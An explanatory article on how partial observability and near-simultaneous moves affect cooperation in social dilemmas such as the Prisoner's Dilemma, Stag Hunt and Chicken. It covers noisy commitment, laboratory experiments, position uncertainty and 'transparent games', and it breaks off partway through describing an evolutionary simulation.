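# Partial observability and near-simultaneous decisions in social dilemmas: how information leaks between players

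## What does a simultaneous-move game assume about information?

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, yet each person has a reason not to cooperate. For example, when fishing crews share one stock of fish, each crew earns more by taking a larger catch, but the stock collapses if they all do. Economists, biologists and computer scientists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In the simplest models, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect (act selfishly), without knowing what the other has chosen.

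People rarely decide under those conditions. Two drivers approaching a narrow bridge from opposite ends watch each other slow down or speed up. A fishing crew can see some of the other boats and can only guess at the number of fish. What players know about each other and about the world can change which choice makes sense, but the standard models fix this knowledge by assumption.

### Four payoffs and three games

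A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. With two players and two actions, a symmetric game has four of them: R, the reward each player gets when both cooperate; P, the punishment each gets when both defect; S, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector; and T, the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call a game a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

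1. R > P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S. Mutual cooperation beats being the only one to cooperate.
3. 2R > T + S. Two cooperators earn more between them than a defector and a cooperator do.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both. The first is greed: a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. The second is fear: a player who expects the other to defect does better to defect too.

*Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes the third condition as a preference for mutual cooperation over alternating between cooperation and defection. Where it fails, two players can do better by taking turns exploiting each other, so steady cooperation may not be the best outcome. Not every game called a Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which tests AI language models on 38 games, includes a "harsh"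 Prisoner's Dilemma in which R is 3, T is 7 and S is 0. Players who alternate average 3.5 a round, while players who always cooperate average 3.

Three games recur throughout the literature. These are the versions that Leibo and colleagues print, with player 1's payoff first in each pair:

| Game | Both cooperate (CC) | Only player 1 cooperates (CD) | Only player 2 cooperates (DC) | Both defect (DD) | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
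|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two suspects and offer each a lighter sentence for implicating the other. Staying silent is cooperation and confessing is defection. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and crash if neither swerves. Swerving is cooperation.

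The Stag Hunt's place on the list is open to question, because no player gains by betraying a cooperator. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* presents it as a coordination problem in which individual and collective interests align. It qualifies as a dilemma only because players may defect out of fear that others will.

### What a player should do without seeing anything

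A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best response to both cooperation (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and defection (1 rather than 0). Defection is therefore strictly dominant, meaning that it does better than the alternatives whatever the other player does. Neither of the other two games has a dominant action.

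The difference is clearer if the player has only a belief about the other. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates.

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating yields 3p on average and defecting yields 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1. Defecting is better by exactly 1 at every value of p.
- In the Stag Hunt, cooperating yields 4p and defecting yields 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Cooperating is better when p is above one half.
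- In Chicken, cooperating yields 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 and defecting yields 4p. Cooperating is better when p is *below* one half.

A selfish player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma gains nothing from learning about a choice the other player has already fixed. In the Stag Hunt and in Chicken, this information can reverse the player's decision. A sign that the other player will cooperate is a reason to cooperate in the Stag Hunt, but a reason to defect in Chicken by driving straight on.

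A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing theirs alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, mutual defection, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The Stag Hunt has two in which nobody randomises, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Chicken also has two, and in each one player cooperates by swerving and the other does not. The Stag Hunt and Chicken each have a further equilibrium in which both players cooperate with probability one half, because at that probability the two actions have the same expected payoff.

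This solution requires each player to respond correctly to the other's choice without having seen it, which raises the question of how players know what to expect. *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) offers one answer. If members of large populations repeatedly play the game with strangers, and everyone in a given role keeps choosing the same action, players learn from experience what to expect of a partner, though they have no information about that particular person. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) states more bluntly that the solution identifies stable outcomes but leaves open how players reach them. This gap matters in the Stag Hunt, which has two stable outcomes, because a player who can't see the other's choice has to guess which outcome the partner expects.

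Osborne and Rubinstein caution that some people would feel guilty about defecting on a cooperator, which changes their payoffs. If guilt subtracts 2 points, T in the table above falls from 4 to 2, greed disappears, and the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. An experimenter who sees people cooperate therefore can't immediately conclude that they picked up a clue about each other, because their payoffs may have differed from those in the table.

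### Simultaneous means "without knowing"

In a simultaneous-move game, each player chooses without knowing what the others have chosen, even if they choose at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two rival firms that plan marketing campaigns. One may commit months before the other, but the game is still simultaneous-move as long as neither learns of the other's plan before fixing its own. Conversely, two people who act half a second apart are in a sequential game if the second has seen the first one's move and still has time to adjust.

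Game theorists make this precise by drawing the game as a tree. At each fork one player chooses, each branch is an action, and each tip carries the payoffs. The Prisoner's Dilemma looks like this:

```
                    Player 1
                  C /      \ D
                   /        \
   Player 2       a . . . . . b
              C /  \ D    C /  \ D
             3,3   0,4   4,0   1,1
```

The tree places player 1 at the top, as if he moved first, but the dotted line joins positions *a* and *b* into an information set, a group of positions that the player about to move cannot tell apart. Player 2 knows that player 1 has chosen but not what he chose, so she must pick the same action at both positions. She therefore has only two strategies, C and D, and the tree describes the same game as the two-by-two table, regardless of which player is at the top.

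Without the dotted line, player 2 sees player 1's move before choosing and has four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy player 1, or do the opposite of player 1. Copying is the simplest form of conditional cooperation, and she could not use it before because she could not see player 1's move.

Without the line, the game can be solved by backward induction, which starts from the last choices and works towards the first. At *a*, player 2 gets 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so she defects. At *b*, she gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so she defects there too. Player 1 can foresee both answers, so he expects 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and he defects. The outcome is the same as when player 2 cannot see player 1's move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this result to argue against a popular reading of the story, that the prisoners confess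 because the police keep them in separate rooms. Letting them talk would not help, because even a suspect who fully believes a partner's promise of silence does better to confess. Game theorists call such non-binding promises cheap talk.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is unusually insensitive to information, so it is a poor basis for generalising. Backward induction needs a game that ends after a known number of moves and in which every player sees all earlier moves. In a Stag Hunt tree with the dotted line added, the method fails at the first step because player 2 does not know whether she is at *a* or *b*. She should cooperate at *a* (4 rather than 3) and defect at *b* (1 rather than 0). Her choice therefore depends on what she believes about player 1, whose choice depends on what he believes about her.

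### Two things a player may not know

In all of this, the players know the payoffs and the rules, and only the other's current choice is hidden. The state of the world can be hidden too. Poker is the opposite of the Prisoner's Dilemma in this respect, because players see every bet but not each other's cards. The fishing crew lacks both kinds of information, since it knows neither how many fish remain nor what the boats over the horizon are catching.

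Formally, a hidden card looks like another player's unseen move. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, describe the usual method, which adds a "chance player" who makes the game's random moves according to fixed and publicly known odds. A hidden card is then a chance move that some player did not see, and an information set can represent it.

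The effects on a dilemma differ, though. Suppose chance picks the Stag Hunt with probability q and the Prisoner's Dilemma otherwise, and neither player learns which. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 + q on average and defecting yields 4 − q. Greed, the gain from defecting, is therefore 1 − 2q, which falls to zero when q reaches one half. Fear stays at 1 whatever the value of q. Not knowing the game thus changes the players' incentives, and as long as neither knows it, they can't learn it by watching each other. If one player does know, her move may reveal which game it is to a player who glimpses it.

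The terminology here can be misleading. Game theorists say every simultaneous-move game has "imperfect information" because each player chooses without knowing the other's move. Leibo and colleagues, who work in machine learning, call the same matrix games "perfectly observable" because they have a single state, which both players see. Both descriptions are correct, since the first is about the players' moves and the second is about the state.

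Classical game trees record what a player knows when it is her turn to move. Kovařík and colleagues point out that they do not record what the waiting players know, or who observed what and when, and in general nobody can recover these facts from the tree. This matters once information leaks, because it makes a difference whether player 2 saw player 1's move in secret or in plain view. In their example, a friend would gladly collect a traveller from the airport. Each may know that the other would be pleased, but unless they have talked about it, the traveller should probably take a taxi. They lack common knowledge, in which both know a thing, both know that both know it, and so on.

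### What the matrix leaves out

Leibo and colleagues listed five features of real dilemmas that matrix games omit:

1. Real dilemmas extend over time.
2. "Cooperate" and "defect" are labels for policies, meaning rules that link what an agent observes to what it does. They do not describe single acts.
3. Cooperation can come in degrees.
4. Players decide "only quasi-simultaneously": player 1 may catch the beginnings of player 2's choice early enough to act on them, and the reverse.
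5. Players decide while "only having partial information about the state of the world" and about what the others are up to.

The fourth and fifth points correct opposite errors in the matrix game. Its players know less about each other than real people do, who can glimpse a choice as it takes shape, and more about the world, since real people may not know what the choice is worth. A more realistic model therefore has to add information about other players' choices and remove information about payoffs, and there is no reason to expect the two changes to affect cooperation in the same direction.

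Some of the listed objections apply only to the two-by-two table, not to game theory in general. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that repeated play, continuous actions and game trees can capture some of the missing features. Osborne observes that an "action" in a matrix may itself be a complete plan for every contingency, so a model without time can still represent events that unfold over time. But the players must then settle the whole plan at the outset, and someone must be able to write it down. Leibo and colleagues reply with two simulated games, Gathering and Wolfpack. Both can be reduced to a Prisoner's Dilemma table, yet the same change in the learning agents has different effects in the two games.

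Matrix games are still popular for good reasons. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024) credits them with stating a dilemma compactly, letting laboratories around the world run the same experiment, and giving an exact prediction to compare with what people do. Its main criticism is that matrix games treat cooperation or defection as a single choice, whereas people take small steps, such as walking forward or opening a door, and only the whole sequence amounts to one or the other. Often no single moment in the sequence separates cooperation from defection. If so, it is also unclear when a partner saw or missed the move.

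## What changes when one player sees the other's move first?

The simplest leak is a complete one: player 1 moves, and player 2 sees exactly what he did before she chooses. Backward induction then solves all three games. With the same payoffs as before, the results are:

| Game | Player 2's best reply to cooperation | Player 2's best reply to defection | Player 1 gets by cooperating | Player 1 gets by defecting | Outcome |
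|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect (4, not 3) | Defect (1, not 0) | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperate (4, not 3) | Defect (1, not 0) | 4 | 1 | 4, 4 |
| Chicken | Defect (4, not 3) | Cooperate (1, not 0) | 1 | 4 | 4, 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma still ends in mutual defection when player 2 sees player 1's move first. If player 2 could bind herself to copying player 1, he would earn 3 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so he would cooperate and both would gain. A promise she was free to break would not change the outcome.

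The Stag Hunt improves for both players when player 2 sees player 1's move first. Once player 1 has cooperated, player 2 can cooperate without the risk of doing so alone, and player 1 needs only to trust that she prefers a payoff of 4 to 3. Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, because if player 2 plans to defect whatever she sees, player 1's best response is to defect too. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium, because player 2 would get 3 instead of 4 if she defected after player 1 cooperated. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if every player would want to stick to their plan from any point in the game, including points that the plans never reach.

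In Chicken, the first driver commits to going straight. The second can then swerve and get 1, or crash and get 0. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that a commitment works only if it is irreversible and the rival reliably learns of it.

Player 2 gets only 1 here if she can see player 1's move, whereas each driver expects a payoff of 2 when neither sees the other and both randomise. She does worse because player 1 knows she can see, a point that Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, take from the game theorist Neyman. If she watched in secret while he still swerved half the time, she would earn 4 when he swerved and 1 when he didn't, or 2.5 on average. A player in her position should therefore want the other to know that she can't see. Poulsen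 (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, ran a bargaining experiment in which a player could commit to not seeing what the other would demand. People learned to do this, but only after a long time.

### What a little noise does to commitment

Real observers misread things. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in the second mover's view eliminates the first mover's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which has a leader and a follower with two actions each. Suppose the leader is a firm choosing a large or a normal output, and the follower is a rival choosing a small or a normal one. The leader's payoff comes first:

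| | Follower: small | Follower: normal |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: large** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: normal** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees nothing, normal output is dominant for the leader, because it earns him 6 rather than 5 when the follower chooses small output and 4 rather than 3 when she chooses normal. The follower's best response is also normal output, and each player gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, she chooses small output when he chooses large, and normal output when he chooses normal. The leader then chooses large output and gets 5, so he gains one point from being able to commit.

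Now give the follower a signal that is right 99 times in 100. Bagwell's argument concerns pure-strategy equilibria, in which nobody randomises:

1. Suppose the leader chooses large for certain. In an equilibrium the follower's expectations are correct, so she is sure of this before she looks.
2. If her signal reads "normal", she concludes that it is one of the rare errors. She therefore chooses small whatever the signal.
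3. The leader foresees this. Since the signal will not affect her choice, he can switch to normal and earn 6 instead of 5. Large output is therefore not part of any pure-strategy equilibrium.
4. Suppose instead that he chooses normal for certain. She dismisses any "large" signal as an error and chooses normal. He gets 4 and would get 3 by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

The only pure-strategy equilibrium is thus the one the players would reach if the follower saw nothing. This holds even if the signal is 99.99 per cent accurate. It changes only when the signal is perfect, because a follower who sees "normal" then can't attribute it to error and must conclude that the leader has departed from the plan.

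The reasoning is valid, but its first step requires the follower to be absolutely certain of the leader's choice without having observed it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object that in practice she may doubt his rationality, his preferences or his beliefs. In Bagwell's game, she should choose small output whenever she thinks large output is more likely than not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, therefore implies that she should ignore a signal that is 99 per cent accurate only if her initial estimate of the chance of large output is below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent. For a signal that is 90 per cent accurate, the thresholds are 10 and 90 per cent.

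### An equilibrium that saves the leader's advantage

The leader can create some of this doubt himself. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed equilibria, in which players randomise. With the 99 per cent signal, one such equilibrium has the leader choose large with probability 0.99. He then chooses normal exactly as often as the signal errs, so a "normal" signal is as likely to be false as true. After that signal the follower is indifferent between her options, and she chooses small 49 per cent of the time. After a "large" signal she always chooses small. Her behaviour leaves the leader indifferent too, so neither gains by changing. He earns 4.99 on average and she earns 2.01, almost the same as the 5 and 2 they would get if she saw his move perfectly.

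Turocy calculates that an equilibrium with this much commitment exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the point to games with many players. They showed that, except in special cases, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game has a close counterpart when noise is small.

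Bagwell's game also has a second mixed equilibrium, in which the leader chooses large only 1 per cent of the time, so theorists still had to say which equilibrium players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection theory that picks the high-commitment equilibrium. But Schlag and Oechsler's *Loss of Commitment?* compared several models of learning and evolution and found that only one always led to the high-commitment outcome. All the others allowed players to settle on the outcome without commitment, and in typical cases that was the only long-run result.

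Huck and Müller studied the question in the laboratory with 120 economics undergraduates in Berlin. They assigned 40 to each of three treatments, in which the signal was right 100, 99 or 90 per cent of the time. The payoffs, in German marks, had the same structure as Bagwell's. Students kept one role for five rounds and met a new partner each time. In the noisy treatments, the leader put his written choice inside an envelope, and a numbered chip drawn from an urn determined whether the experimenters wrote a true or a false signal on the outside. The follower had to decide before opening the envelope. Another 22 students played ten rounds with the 90 per cent signal.

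| Signal accuracy | Leaders who committed in the first round | Leaders who committed in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Beginners with the 90 per cent signal behaved somewhat as Bagwell's equilibrium implies, but they moved away from it with experience. In the noisy treatments, followers disregarded only 16 of the 212 signals indicating that the leader had committed, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they would disregard all of them. Leaders learned that followers believed the signals, so they committed more often.

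The followers didn't need a theory of mixed equilibria to do this. Between a quarter and two thirds of leaders committed in the first round of the noisy sessions, well within the range where a follower should trust her signal. The samples are small, though, and some results have more mundane explanations. Huck and Müller attribute the lack of progress in the 100 per cent treatment partly to boredom, because students who had understood the game after two rounds began to vary their choices for the sake of it.

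### When looking costs something

A follower may also have to pay to see the leader's move. Várdy analysed this case in 2004, and Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain the result by the same logic as Bagwell's. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader does, so she won't pay even a tiny sum to find out. The leader knows she won't look, so he behaves as if he were unobserved. Unlike someone who sees a move by chance, this follower chooses whether to look, and she has a reason to pay only if she is unsure of the leader's move.

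With a few discrete actions, a mixed equilibrium again preserves the leader's advantage if the cost of looking is low enough. Morgan and Várdy's *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) extends the negative result to many standard games with a continuous range of actions, where a small cost of looking leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the leader's action were unobservable. The advantage returns if the players are boundedly rational and sometimes make mistakes. Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* shows that, in contests over a prize, it can also return if the follower can buy a cheap, imprecise signal instead of choosing between a perfect view and none. Consistent with this, leaders in an earlier experiment by Morgan and Várdy, which Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer review, kept their advantage when the cost of looking was low and lost it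 when the cost was high.

### Which dilemmas are vulnerable to noise?

Bagwell's general result applies to all three dilemmas. If the signal of the first move is noisy, the pure-strategy equilibria are exactly those of the game in which neither player sees the other's move. Bagwell's own game is not a social dilemma, since the follower prefers the outcome without commitment.

Selfish players in a Prisoner's Dilemma have no advantage to lose, because they defect either way. In the Stag Hunt and Chicken, the leader's preferred outcome is already an equilibrium of the blind game, so noise cannot remove it, but noise does remove the guarantee that the players will reach it. In the Stag Hunt, a follower who is certain that the leader will defect treats any sign of cooperation as an error, and mutual defection becomes an equilibrium that backward induction no longer rules out. In Chicken, a follower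 who is certain that the leader will swerve can drive straight and leave the leader with a payoff of 1.

These bad outcomes occur only if the follower is very stubborn. In the Stag Hunt with a 90 per cent signal, the follower should cooperate when she sees a sign of cooperation, provided she initially thought the leader had more than a 10 per cent chance of cooperating. A leader who expects her to follow the signal earns 3.6 on average by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting.

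Noise does more damage in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the second player prefers to reciprocate. Suppose player 1 is selfish, but guilt lowers player 2's payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 4 to 2, so she prefers to copy his move. If she sees his move perfectly, he cooperates, because this earns him 3 rather than 1. If the signal she sees is even slightly noisy, Bagwell's argument applies. If she were certain that he would cooperate, she would cooperate whatever the signal, so he would defect and earn 4. Mutual defection is again the only pure-strategy equilibrium.

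Here too the damage depends on how certain she is. If she simply believes a signal that is right with probability a, he gets 3a by cooperating and 4 − 3a by defecting, so he should cooperate whenever a is above two thirds. Even a fairly unreliable signal of his move is therefore enough to make cooperation worthwhile for him, provided that she reciprocates.

### What people do when they know the other's choice

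Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, had people play Prisoner's Dilemmas in which they sometimes learned the other player's choice first. Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues (2019), in *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games*, give the cooperation rates:

| What the participant knew | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
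| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing | 37% |

The last figure is surprising because the other player must have either cooperated or defected, so a person who would defect in both cases should also defect without being told which occurred. This is the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, and many participants violated it. The same people took part in all three conditions, and other researchers have replicated the pattern several times.

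Shafir and Tversky explain this by suggesting that people under uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility separately. Nobandegani and colleagues offer a more mechanical account, in which people judge their options by imagining very few outcomes, perhaps only one for each. In one of the original games, mutual cooperation paid 75, mutual defection 30, lone cooperation 25 and lone defection 85. A player who doesn't know the other's choice may happen to compare the 75 from mutual cooperation with the 30 from mutual defection, which makes cooperation look attractive. A player who knows the other's choice can only compare 75 with 85, or 25 with 30. Their model reproduces the pattern, although comparing 75 with 30 is a mistake because it changes the other player's choice along with one's own.

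Whatever the cause, people here cooperated less when they learned that the other player had cooperated than when they learned nothing. Applying the three cooperation rates to the payoffs of that one game gives a rough estimate of what a selfish first mover can expect. If his choice is hidden, he expects about 44 from cooperating and 50 from defecting. If it is visible, he expects 33 from cooperating and just under 32 from defecting. Visibility makes cooperating slightly better for him than defecting, but he earns less than he would if his choice were hidden.

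Reciprocity appears to matter more in other experiments. In *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Clark and Sefton, 2001), British and American subjects played a version of the game in which the second mover saw the first mover's choice. That choice influenced cooperation more than any other factor examined, including the size of the incentives and the subjects' gender. Clark and Sefton concluded that cooperators were mostly returning a favour and were not unconditional altruists. But cooperation fell as subjects repeated the game, and second movers reciprocated less when doing so cost them more.

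With the payoffs in this section's first table, a selfish first mover gains by cooperating if more than a third of second movers copy him and the rest always defect. He can't reuse an estimate of that share from one game in another. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (*Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, 2022) had people play eight sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs. Few second movers were conditional cooperators in all eight, and most changed their strategy from game to game. Conditional cooperation therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed trait.

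The order of moves matters in another way when the same players meet repeatedly, with no fixed end. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium even for selfish players, and so can mutual defection, which makes the choice resemble a Stag Hunt. Ghidoni and Suetens, in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, compared simultaneous and sequential play in this kind of repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Moving in sequence does not change the conditions under which cooperation is an equilibrium, but it leaves players less uncertain about each other. Sequential play raised cooperation by around 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were intermediate, but made little difference when they were very weak or very strong.

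### Players who don't know their place in the queue

When selfish players move in sequence in a game played only once, the last player defects because she has nobody left to influence, and the player before her can foresee this. *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty* (Gallice and Monzón, 2018) shows that such players can still cooperate, without repeating the game, if they don't know their positions in the sequence.

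The main example is a public goods game. Each of n players in turn either contributes 1 to a common pool or defects by keeping it. The pool is multiplied by r, a number between 1 and n, and split equally among all players. Each player sees what the last few players before her did and is otherwise equally likely to be anywhere in the line. Suppose everyone follows the rule "contribute unless you see a defection".

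With ten players and r = 2.5, a player who sees only contributions can expect everyone else to contribute if she does, which gives her 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. If she defects, everyone after her will defect too, and she gets 0.25 for each player who contributed before her. That is 0.25 in second place and 2.25 in tenth. Players who knew that they were eighth or later would defect, those before them would anticipate it, and cooperation would unravel.

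Now suppose she sees one contributor and knows only that she isn't first. On average she is in sixth place, with five contributions already made, so she expects 1.25 from defecting and does better by contributing. The first player sees nobody and can infer her position, but she has the strongest reason to contribute because everyone else moves after her.

If each player sees m predecessors, full contribution is an equilibrium when

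r ≥ 2 × (1 + (m − 1)/(n − m + 1)).

Below this value of r, nobody contributes in any equilibrium. Seeing further back makes cooperation harder. With ten players, r must be at least 2 when each sees one predecessor, 2.5 when each sees three, and about 2.86 when each sees four. A player who has watched four others move knows that she is at least fifth, so she has fewer people left to influence. Gallice and Monzón also show that cooperation requires a higher r when players get hints about their position, and that full cooperation can arise in the same way in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

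Experiments give the theory partial support. Anwar and Georgalos (2023), in *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*, varied how much subjects knew about their position and about earlier moves. They classified about a quarter of subjects as behaving in line with the theory. Most of the others were conditional cooperators, and few were free riders. Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025), in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested groups of five. Around 30 per cent of subjects fitted the theory, but in this game the majority were free riders.

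That majority matters even to a player who accepts Gallice and Monzón's reasoning. She contributes because she expects her contribution to lead everyone after her to contribute too. If most of them will defect whatever they see, her contribution will influence only a few people, and a selfish player may do better to defect as well.

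## What if each player only has a chance of seeing the other's move?

Two drivers who reach a narrow bridge at about the same time have no fixed order of moves. One may commit early enough for the other to notice, or both may commit before either can react. Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games*, modelled such encounters as "transparent games". In each round, one of three things happens:

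1. Player 1 sees player 2's choice before making his own.
2. Player 2 sees player 1's choice before making hers.
3. Neither sees the other's choice.

In the prisoners' story, the game is transparent if the police question the two suspects face to face and let them answer in any order, even at the same time.

The probability that a player sees the partner's choice before making their own is called p_see. When both players have the same p_see, the fraction of rounds in which neither sees the other's choice is 1 − 2p_see, so p_see can't exceed 0.5.

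In a transparent game, a player who sees her partner's move sees it correctly and knows that she has seen it. The uncertainty is the first mover's, since he can't tell whether the other player will see his move in time. In Bagwell's game, by contrast, the follower could dismiss her signal as an error.

### How reaction times determine p_see

Suppose a player can see her partner's move only if she acts at least 50 milliseconds later. Their reaction times are equal on average, and the gap between them is normally distributed around zero. If the gap has a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds, she sees her partner's move in about 2 per cent of rounds, so p_see is about 0.02. With a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, p_see is about 0.31, and with one second it is about 0.48.

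At one extreme, the players always act too close together to react, so p_see is 0 and the game is simultaneous. At the other, one player always acts early enough for the other to see. Each player is equally likely to be the one who sees, so p_see is 0.5 and the game is sequential with a random order of moves. In the previous section the order was fixed, so the first mover's probability of seeing was 0 and the second mover's was 1.

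### One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma

A plan for a one-shot transparent game has three parts: what to do after seeing nothing, after seeing the partner cooperate, and after seeing the partner defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player who has seen the partner's choice defects either way, as the second player does in the game with a fixed order.

The remaining choice is what a player does blind, without having seen the other's move. Cooperating blind can be better than defecting only if the partner may see it and return it. Suppose player 2 normally defects but returns cooperation that she sees with probability x. With the payoffs used so far, player 1 earns 3 × p_see × x from cooperating blind and 1 − p_see from defecting blind. Both figures leave out the rounds in which he sees her move first. When p_see is 0.5, cooperating blind earns more if x is above one third, the same share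 of reciprocators that a first mover needs when the order is fixed. When p_see is below one quarter, defecting blind earns more even if she always reciprocates.

A selfish player 2 has no reason to reciprocate, and Unakafov and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game leads to mutual defection. But as long as nobody cooperates, players willing to reciprocate do no worse than others, because they have no cooperation to reciprocate. In an evolving population, this willingness can therefore spread by chance until it becomes advantageous to cooperate without seeing the other's move. Players who exploit the new cooperators can then bring defection back.

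### Chicken and the concert game

Visibility changes the equilibria of Chicken. Suppose player 2 insists on driving straight unless she sees player 1 drive straight, in which case she swerves. If player 1 follows the same rule, he can expect the following:

- With probability p_see he sees her driving straight, swerves and gets 1.
- With probability p_see she sees him driving straight and swerves, so he gets 4.
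- With probability 1 − 2p_see neither sees the other, and they crash and get 0.

If he insists when he has seen nothing, he earns 5p_see on average. If he gives way instead, she drives straight in every case and he earns 1. "Insist unless you see the other insist" is therefore a best response to itself when 5p_see is at least 1, or p_see is at least 1/5. Above that value this rule is the only equilibrium, while below it there are three equilibria, as in the blind game.

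Unakafov and colleagues worked mainly with a different game, known as Bach-or-Stravinsky. Two friends prefer different concerts, but each would rather go with the other than alone. If one insists on a favourite and the other gives way, they get 4 and 3. If both insist, each goes alone to the preferred concert and gets 2. If both give way, each goes alone to the other concert and gets 1. (In the paper's formulas for this game, R is the payoff when both insist, not the reward for mutual cooperation.)

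In Chicken, the same rule earns 3p_see + 4p_see + 2(1 − 2p_see), or 2 + 3p_see, while always giving way earns 3, so the threshold is 1/3. This is lower than in the concert game because a driver who is seen insisting gains 3 points (4 instead of 1) and risks only 1. In the concert game, the possible gain and loss are both 1 point.

Putting both sets of payoffs into the paper's formulas gives each player's average earnings in the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy:

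| p_see | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2 | 1.59 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Concert game | 2.5 | 2.67 | 2.83 | 2.97 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

More visibility is always better for the players in the concert game, but a little visibility hurts them in Chicken. Each driver becomes bolder because the other might see him and swerve, but the other usually doesn't see him. At a p_see of 0.2 they crash in three rounds out of five, and they do no better than drivers who can't see each other's move until p_see reaches 0.4.

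The paper leaves out the Stag Hunt, but the same calculation applies. Suppose both hunters defect by hunting hare when they can't see the other's move, but each would join a partner they saw going for the stag. A hunter who goes for the stag without seeing the other's move then earns 4p_see, compared with 1 − p_see for hunting hare, so he should switch to the stag when p_see is above 1/5. If hunters respond sensibly to what they see, a modest chance of being seen is enough to make mutual defection unstable.

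### Strategies with twelve numbers

When the same players meet repeatedly, each can also respond to earlier rounds. Unakafov and colleagues simulated players who remember the previous round, which has four possible outcomes. In the current round, a player may see the other cooperate, see the other defect, or see nothing. A strategy is therefore a list of twelve probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of previous outcome and current observation.

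Win-stay, lose-shift is an example. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A player following this strategy counts 5 and 3 as wins and repeats the move that earned them, and counts 1 and 0 as losses and changes. One version of the strategy for transparent games looks like this:

| Last round (own move, partner's move) | Sees nothing | Sees cooperation | Sees defection |
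|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first column is the classic strategy, which lets two players recover from a mistake. If one defects by accident, she gets 5 and defects again, while her partner gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. The last column adds the safeguard that a player never cooperates with someone she can see defecting.

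The simulation imitated natural selection in an infinitely large population:

1. Each run began with five randomly drawn strategies in equal shares. All probabilities lay between 0.001 and 0.999, so every player occasionally made mistakes.
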